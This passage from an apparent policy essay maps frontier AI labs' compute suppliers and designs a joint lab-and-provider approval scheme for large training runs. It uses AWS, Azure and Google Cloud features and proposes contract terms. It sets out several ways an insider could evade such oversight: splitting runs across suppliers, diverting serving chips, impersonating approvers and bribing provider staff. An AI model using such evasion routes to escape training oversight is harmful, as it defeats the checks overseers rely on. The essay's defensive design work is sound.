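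Much of this capacity does not exist yet. Better Data Center Project's *How AI is powered* (2026) could match only 5.9 to 9.6 gigawatts of Anthropic's contracts to specific sites. Parekh cites a projection by the newsletter Measured AI that Anthropic's capacity will rise from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 gigawatts in 2026 and more than 15 in 2028. By that projection, about a third of the contracted capacity will be running at the end of this year.

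The contracts are also a poor guide to who supplies Anthropic today. In the third quarter of 2026, short-term deals made up $5.0 billion of its $9.9 billion bill for computing and infrastructure. Anthropic does not name the supplier, but SpaceX earned about the same amount that quarter from a customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic. If these are the same payments, SpaceX, the parent company of a rival lab, provided about half of Anthropic's computing by cost. SpaceX's share of the machines was probably smaller, because Anthropic pays much more for short-term capacity.

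### Anthropic's leased sites and chips

Anthropic wants to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. It is therefore setting up its own sites under a program called Anthropic Direct, which it expects to make up a growing share of its computing investment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). Anthropic leases the chips and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. The first of these sites opened this year (Global Data Center Hub, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion*).

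By the end of June, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. In August it announced a partnership with the investors Macquarie and GIC. Their new company, Theseus Infrastructure, will develop and operate data centers and lease them to Anthropic, according to Macquarie (2026). Anthropic is also buying up to two gigawatts of chips from AMD, with the first due in the first half of 2027, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic to buy up to 2 gigawatts of GPU capacity from AMD* (2026).

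Anthropic's first custom data centers, in Texas and New York, matter for a second approver because Anthropic may well train models there. When it announced them, Anthropic said they would support frontier research and development.

### OpenAI

OpenAI expects to spend about $750 billion on computing through 2030 and plans to have 30 gigawatts by then, according to Parekh. These are forecasts, and its operating capacity is much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The world total was equal to about 20 million H100s, so OpenAI's share was equal to roughly two to three million.

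OpenAI depended heavily on Microsoft in 2025, when about 81% of its cost of revenue went to the company, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Cost of revenue mainly covers serving customers, so this figure doesn't show where OpenAI trained its models. OpenAI has since spread its computing more widely, including through large contracts with Oracle and Amazon. At a site under construction in New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that this site will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, roughly twice what OpenAI used in total in late 2025.

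OpenAI is also moving toward leased buildings. In June, Dong Jing reported for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn that the company had put aside its near-term plans to build data centers and looked for sites to lease. In August, it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. Dong notes that companies that lease data centers usually buy and run the servers themselves. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said it makes sense for OpenAI and Anthropic to build for themselves over time.

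### Labs inside larger companies

Google DeepMind trains on Google's own chips in Google's data centers. Google Cloud could refuse a request from DeepMind's leaders, but both report to the same chief executive, so a refusal would be an internal check.

Meta has no cloud business that could act as an approver, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, controls a majority of the shareholder votes. Meta rents some capacity, including from CoreWeave under a contract signed in 2025 for up to $14.2 billion. CoreWeave could act as an outside approver for the machines it supplies, but if it refused a run, Meta could move that run to its own machines.

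SpaceX is an outside provider to Anthropic, but it owns xAI. It could refuse to host Anthropic's training runs, but if Elon Musk wanted a secret run at xAI, he wouldn't need machines from anyone outside his companies.

Chinese developers also differ in how much they rely on outside providers. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu run their own data centers and sell cloud services. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model in 2024 on its own cluster of 2,048 Nvidia chips. Alibaba reportedly paid for part of its 2024 investment in Moonshot AI with cloud credits, so Moonshot has used an outside provider. Much less is public about these companies' current arrangements than about Anthropic's. A contract between an American lab and its provider would not affect the Chinese companies.

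### Who can switch the machines off

A company can supply a lab with computing power without controlling the software that starts jobs. Labs and suppliers rarely publish who controls what at a given site, but the usual division is as follows:

| Arrangement | Example | Who runs the management software | Who outside the lab could switch machines off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloud services | Anthropic on AWS | The hyperscaler, with the lab's job scheduler on top | The hyperscaler, down to a single machine |
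| Whole machines from a specialist | Nscale or Lambda | Mostly the lab, once it has the machines | The specialist, through the network or power supply |
| Leased building and power | OpenAI's SB Energy campus | The lab or a contractor it hires | The landlord, usually for a whole building or hall, and any contractor |
| The parent company's data centers | Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI | The parent company | Nobody independent of the parent company |

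A hyperscaler is best placed to act as second approver because it can stop one job's machines and leave the rest running. A landlord who cut the power to a building would also cut off service to the lab's customers and would probably break the lease. If the landlord has borrowed against that lease, its bank would object too.

At some sites it is hard to say who the provider is. Parekh describes a 330-megawatt campus in Louisiana that should start operating in the second quarter of 2027. Hut 8, a bitcoin miner that now builds data centers, is developing it. Fluidstack will lease and operate it, and Anthropic will supply the chips, which Google designed. Hut 8 could cut the power but would know almost nothing about the computing jobs running there. Fluidstack would have more direct access to the machines, but it works for Anthropic and would normally follow instructions from Anthropic's managers.

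The chips may belong to yet another company. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* mentions a reported chip lease of about $36 billion that is kept off Anthropic's balance sheet. A leasing company can normally repossess its chips if it isn't paid, but repossession is far too slow to stop a training run.

Anthropic has also built software that assigns jobs to chips across its cloud providers. Forlini reports that the software lowers Anthropic's costs and its dependence on any one supplier. An insider who controlled it could also send a secret run to the site with the weakest check, without signing a new contract.

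### How much of one supplier's capacity a run needs

Training runs are small compared with these contracts. Jared Kaplan said in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took less than $10^{26}$ operations to train, and that outsiders' estimates had usually been too high.

A cluster of 32,500 H100s could finish a run of $10^{26}$ operations in 90 days. It would need about 46 megawatts, less than 1% of the 5 gigawatts projected for Anthropic this year. Renting the chips for the run at $2.50 per chip-hour would cost less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter.

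Almost any of Anthropic's suppliers could therefore host such a run alone. Volta's contract, for example, averages $1.7 billion a year, enough to rent about 76,000 H100s at the same price. Once in place, those machines could finish the run in 38 days. If Amazon and Google both refused to host the run, the other 3.8 gigawatts in The Information's count would still be about 80 times what it needs, although much of that capacity is not yet running.

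A larger run would leave fewer choices of supplier. A run of $10^{27}$ operations over 90 days would take about 460 megawatts of H100s, the size of Anthropic's whole deal with Nscale, which starts at the end of 2027 (Kobie, 2026, *Reports: Anthropic signs $45bn cloud computing deal with Nscale*). Newer chips do more work per watt, so they would need less power. An insider might still need one of the largest suppliers to train a model far beyond any the lab had trained, but Kaplan's figures suggest that an insider could match most of this year's Claude models without one.

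### Separate approvals or a shared total

Anthropic has well over a dozen suppliers. If each one approves runs separately, an insider needs only one of them to agree. Suppose each of $n$ suppliers would refuse an unapproved run with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that at least one would accept it is

$$1 - p^n$$

With 12 suppliers that each refuse 90% of the time, this is 72%. Even if each refuses 99% of the time, it is 11%.

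Real suppliers would not decide independently. If they all had the same contract clause, most would probably refuse together. An executive who asked several suppliers would also risk one calling the board. But the executive would probably start with a young company that could not afford to lose the lab's business. The executive could also divide the run so that each supplier saw a job below the threshold.

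To prevent that, the suppliers could add up the lab's computation across all of them and require approval once the total passed the threshold. They would have to tell one another, or someone they all trusted, how much computing the lab used at each site and when. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX all compete with Anthropic, and each could see from the combined record how much Anthropic relied on the others. A supplier that knew the lab had no spare capacity elsewhere could charge more. The suppliers also compete for the lab's business, so they might break antitrust law by sharing this information directly.

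If every supplier also had to consent to each run, mistaken refusals and delays would hold up legitimate runs. If each of 12 suppliers independently blocked or delayed 2% of requests by mistake, about 22% of the lab's approved runs would be held up by at least one supplier, including runs that would never have used that supplier's machines.

The shared total would also have gaps. At a leased site where the lab runs its own servers, the landlord may know only how much power the building draws. The suppliers would have to rely on the lab for the other figures, and the insider might be the one who provides them.

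## How a joint approval by lab and provider could be built

A cloud provider could require joint approval, at least for the machines it supplies. AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft do not appear to offer this for training runs, but each has built parts of it for other purposes, such as billing, backups and technical support. The main design choice is where to put the limit so that nobody at the lab can remove it alone.

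### An outside party holds the management account

The AWS management account, which sets service control policies (SCPs) for all the accounts below it, normally belongs to the customer. Companies that buy AWS through a distributor can instead use a management account that belongs to the distributor. According to AWS's guide for these customers (2024), the distributor holds the management account's root login, and customers keep their own member accounts. If the organization uses SCPs, the distributor has "full control" over what those member accounts can do. TD SYNNEX (2025), a large distributor, sets up a dedicated management account for customers that want SCPs.

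A lab could arrange for someone with no financial stake in selling computing power, such as an audit firm, to hold the management account in place of a distributor. The holder would attach a service control policy (SCP) that bans AI machines in all but a few accounts, and no lab employee could detach it for the chief executive. The executive could not easily get the login from AWS either, because the contract for the management account would be between AWS and the holder.

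This gives the holder too much power. The holder could shut the lab down, and AWS warns that a distributor may also be able to reach a customer's data, which for a lab could include model weights. AWS's *Field Notes* describes a way to split the root login. The reseller keeps the password and the customer keeps the device that generates the second sign-in code, so neither can sign in alone. Any attempt to sign in alerts both companies.

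AWS designed the split root login for resellers whose customers still want to run their own security. The design therefore gives the customer's security team a separate role with full access to the organization, and a lab could use that role to detach the SCP. A joint approval system would have to remove the role's power over SCPs, so that any change to them would need both halves of the root login.

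AWS now gives resellers less reason to hold these accounts. Since November 2025, resellers have been able to take over a customer's bill while the customer keeps full control of its management account (AWS, 2025). A joint approval would need something like the reverse, with the outside party controlling the account and the lab paying, because an audit firm could not take on a computing bill of billions of dollars. AWS also tells customers with special terms, which a frontier lab almost certainly has, to ask their account manager before moving accounts to a distributor.

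An outside holder is the only one of these arrangements that a lab could build mostly from existing AWS features. But the holder has no control over a new organization or over jobs on machines that are already running.

### The provider manages the policies

AWS's *Managed policies for your organization* describes a new service, open to a limited number of customers, in which AWS writes service control policies (SCPs) that a project's users cannot change. One of these policies prevents users from closing the account or removing it from the organization.

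The service also has a spend limit. As a project approaches the limit, AWS applies SCPs that block users from starting machines or SageMaker training jobs. A second approver needs a very similar rule, controlled by the provider, that tightens as a running total approaches a threshold. The total would be in chip-hours instead of dollars, and raising the limit would require a second approval.

The existing rules would be a poor fit for a lab, though. They do not turn off running machines or block the action that creates a HyperPod cluster. They do block requests to finished models, so a lab that reached the limit could cut off its own customers while a training run continued.

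Azure has an older and stronger version called a deny assignment, which blocks chosen actions even for users whose roles allow them, according to Microsoft's *List Azure deny assignments*. It can apply to everyone in a company except a few named users. Azure creates and manages these assignments, and customers cannot edit or delete them. Customers can create one indirectly by protecting a group of resources deployed together, but whoever controls that group can presumably lift the protection.

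Two users on Microsoft's support forum have described the effect. rdecker (2021), in *Deny Assignment*, reports having permission to shut down a virtual machine but being unable to, because a managed application had created a deny assignment. Karpuragaurai (2026), in *System-protected tenant root deny assignment “[UnusualActivity] Full Deny” blocking Trusted Signing*, reports owning the subscription but being unable to use a signing service in it or remove the block. These are individual complaints, but they match the documentation, and they suggest that Microsoft could already stop a lab's most senior administrator from creating GPU machines with a similar deny assignment.

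The weakness is that the provider can remove its own rule without asking anyone at the lab, so the lab's directors would have to trust the provider's internal controls.

### The provider releases machines on two instructions

The provider could also hold back reserved machines until two named groups at the lab have both asked for them. When a customer requests a large block through its Google Cloud account team, Google already has to approve the request, and the customer cannot modify it after that. Google delivers the machines at the start time and deletes any that are using the reservation at the end time. Joint approval would add one step, with Google waiting for the second group's request before it approves.

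AWS's multi-party approval feature could collect the signatures. It holds a sensitive operation until a set number of people on a team agree, for example two out of three. AWS's *Terms and concepts for Multi-party approval* explains that a request expires after 24 hours and that anyone who doesn't respond counts as voting no. Once every invited member has joined, any change to the team's membership needs the team's own approval.

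However, AWS decides which operations the feature can protect. AWS's *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only operations in its backup and payment cryptography services. AWS (2026) added payment cryptography in May, letting customers require a team's approval to import a root certificate, which establishes whom their payment system trusts. A customer cannot use the feature to require approval for starting machines, reserving them or changing an SCP.

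The best basis for a joint approval is for the provider to hold back machines. Consent then has an end date, and an insider who deletes a policy still has no machines to use. A provider-managed rule would still have to cover the machines that a lab already has. An outside holder makes more sense as a fallback if the provider will not take part.

| Part of the design | What exists now | What is missing |
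|---|---|---|
| Approval by several people | AWS multi-party approval | Support for starting or reserving machines |
| Policies the lab cannot remove | AWS managed policies (limited release) and Azure deny assignments | A rule about training runs |
| Management account outside the lab | AWS distributor accounts, with an optional split login | A holder that does not profit from sales |
| Machines released for a fixed period | Google Cloud reservations | Consent from a second group at the lab |
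| Limit on total computation | AWS spend limits, in dollars | A count of training chip-hours |
| Separation of training from serving | Nothing documented for this purpose | Network limits that the provider controls |

### Approvals that already run the other way

Google and Microsoft already sell approval systems that involve two companies, but the customer approves what the provider's staff do. With Google's Access Approval, Google's staff need the customer's consent before they can see the customer's data. According to Google Cloud's *Overview of Access Approval*, each approval has a cryptographic signature, and customers can use their own signing key and revoke an active approval at any time.

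Azure's equivalent is Customer Lockbox. An engineer who needs more access to solve a problem first asks an internal Microsoft system, which may require a manager's approval. If the work involves customer data, the request then goes to the customer and expires after four days without a response. An approval lasts only for the period stated in the request. Microsoft also ignores any approver whom the customer appoints after the process has started. A joint approval for training should copy that rule, because it would stop a chief executive from adding a friendly approver halfway through.

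Both products let the provider skip the customer's approval in some cases. Google may approve a request automatically during an urgent outage, although it turns this off for customers with certain European data controls. Microsoft makes exceptions for some emergencies and for legal demands. Emergency exceptions make sense when an engineer has to restore a broken service, but starting a training run is almost never that urgent, so a joint approval could omit them for new runs.

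### One run from request to expiry

Suppose a lab wants 32,500 H100s for 90 days to train a model with $10^{26}$ operations. Its contract with the provider requires joint approval for any training run above $5 \times 10^{25}$ operations, or about 35 million H100 chip-hours for 16-bit training. Consecutive jobs that continue training the same model count as one run.

Two weeks before the start date, the head of training submits a request that gives the site, the machines, the dates and a ceiling of 77 million chip-hours. The ceiling is 10% above the expected total, to allow for faults and restarts. Two of three research and infrastructure managers must then sign the request, along with two of three directors who do not work for the lab. The chief executive belongs to neither group. The directors get a short summary from a technical adviser who reports to them.

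The 24 hours AWS allows would be tight for directors with other jobs, so the contract gives them four days, as Microsoft does, and treats silence as refusal. The provider also sends both groups a test request every 90 days to find out whether anyone has stopped responding. AWS's *Multi-party approval now supports approval team baselining* (2026) recommends that interval.

The provider's compliance team has two working days to check the signatures against the list of approvers, confirm that the machines and dates match the request, and phone one of the directors on a number the director supplied. If all goes well, the approval is complete a week before the machines are due, and the run is not delayed.

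The consent lasts for 99 days or 77 million chip-hours, whichever comes first. The provider warns both groups two weeks before it runs out, and an extension requires a new request. When the consent expires, the provider takes back the machines, as Google already does at the end of a reservation. In a dedicated cluster, it would instead cut the fast network links between the machines. If the lab hasn't saved the model by then, it loses its latest progress.

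Either group can order a pause at any time, and so can the provider if it has evidence of a forged approval. The lab can replace broken machines without a new request as long as it stays within the ceiling. If the approval system itself fails, existing runs continue and new ones wait.

A provider that refuses a run with valid consent must give a written reason from a list in the contract. The lab can take the dispute to an independent arbitrator, who has five days to decide. In the meantime, the lab can use the machines for smaller jobs or for serving customers.

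### The cost of a day's delay

The H100's implied rental price was $2.95 per chip-hour on November 28, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). One idle day for the 32,500 chips in this example would therefore cost

$$32{,}500 \times 24 \times \$2.95 \approx \$2.3 \text{ million}.$$

Prices vary between sources. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives that transaction price and a mid-October median advertised price of $3.53. At those prices, the day would cost between $2.1 million and $2.8 million. The same number of B200s, at $9.52 an hour, would cost $7.4 million for the day, though the run would need fewer of them.

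At $2.95, the whole run costs about $207 million, and a day's delay adds 1.1% to that. If a lab started six such runs in a year and each lost a day, it would waste about $14 million, which is very small compared with Anthropic's quarterly computing bill of $9.9 billion.

Idle chips may not be the largest cost, because a late start can also delay the finished model. If a new model would raise a lab's $50 billion annual revenue by 10%, each day's delay in releasing it would postpone or lose almost $14 million in sales. A lab would notice a month's delay, so the deadlines matter, but the cost of a few days is too small to be a serious objection to joint approval.

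### If the chief executive orders the contract changed

Under this design, the provider would ignore a change to the approval rule unless both groups had signed it, and would tell every director about the attempt. The executive could replace the managers in the first group, but only the directors' group could approve its own new members.

The executive might try to impersonate the directors instead. Until February, an administrator of the company's AWS sign-in system could reset an approver's login and vote in that person's place. AWS closed that route by emailing approvers a six-digit code to enter with each vote (AWS, 2026). An administrator of the lab's own email system may be able to read the code, so the directors should use email accounts that the lab does not run.

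The design fails if the executive controls the board. A founder with a majority of the votes can usually replace directors who refuse, although the provider's notice might reach those directors in time for them to object publicly. The design also fails if the executive rents enough machines from a supplier with no such contract.

### If an insider moves chips from serving users

An insider who diverts 32,500 chips from the lab's products does not need new machines and so does not trigger the approval process. To prevent this, the provider would have to make the chips that serve users less suitable for training. It could divide them into groups of a few hundred and limit the network speed between groups, which would slow pretraining much more than serving. A lab that wanted to join the groups would have to request joint approval.

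AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft do not document a product that does this. The limits would slow the lab down when it moves chips between legitimate uses, and they would be much less effective against reinforcement learning, because most of it resembles serving. The provider could not impose them at all at sites where the lab runs the network itself.

The provider would therefore also need to watch power and traffic, but it would not have to react quickly. If it took a week to notice the run and cut the links, an insider with 32,500 chips would have done only 8% of the planned training. An insider who took all of a large lab's chips would train faster but would find it impossible to hide.

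### If an employee of the provider is corrupt

A bribed account manager could release machines without consent. The provider can make this harder by requiring two employees from different departments to approve each release, much as Microsoft may require a manager's approval before an engineer gets more access. The release software could also require signatures made with keys that only the lab's two groups hold. The account manager could not forge these signatures, but an engineer who maintains the software might be able to switch off the check.

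A separate system at the provider should therefore send the directors a weekly list of every release and of all the chips the lab is using. To keep a run secret, the conspirators would then need someone who could release the machines and someone who could falsify the list, as well as the insider at the lab. A corrupt employee at the provider could also leak the lab's training plans to a rival team there. The approval process cannot prevent that, so the request should contain as little as possible about the model.

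### Contract terms

AWS's guide for distributors' customers has no terms on notice to a customer's board or liability for wrongful refusal. A lab would have to negotiate them, along with several others:

- **Notice.** The provider must write to every director at least 30 days before it loosens or removes the limit. It must use addresses that came from the directors themselves. A change that tightens the limit can take effect at once.
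- **Coverage.** The provider may not supply the lab with AI machines outside the agreement, including through a new account, a reseller or a subsidiary.
- **Missing consent.** A refusal is never a breach of contract if either group has not signed, so the executive cannot use one as grounds to end the contract.
- **Wrongful refusal.** If both groups have signed and the provider still refuses or misses its deadline, it waives the rent and pays a fixed sum for each idle day. In this example, $2.3 million a day would be reasonable. The total needs a cap, or few providers would accept the job.
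- **Wrongful release.** If the provider supplies a run without consent, it returns all the rent, up to $207 million here. This should be much more than it could owe for a wrongful refusal, so that its staff have a reason to refuse when they are unsure.
- **Termination.** The approval rule lasts as long as the lab uses any of the provider's machines, even if the rest of the contract has ended.

The directors' group also needs the right to enforce these terms on the lab's behalf. A chief executive normally decides whether a company sues a supplier, and would be unlikely to sue one for providing computing power for a secret run that the executive had ordered.
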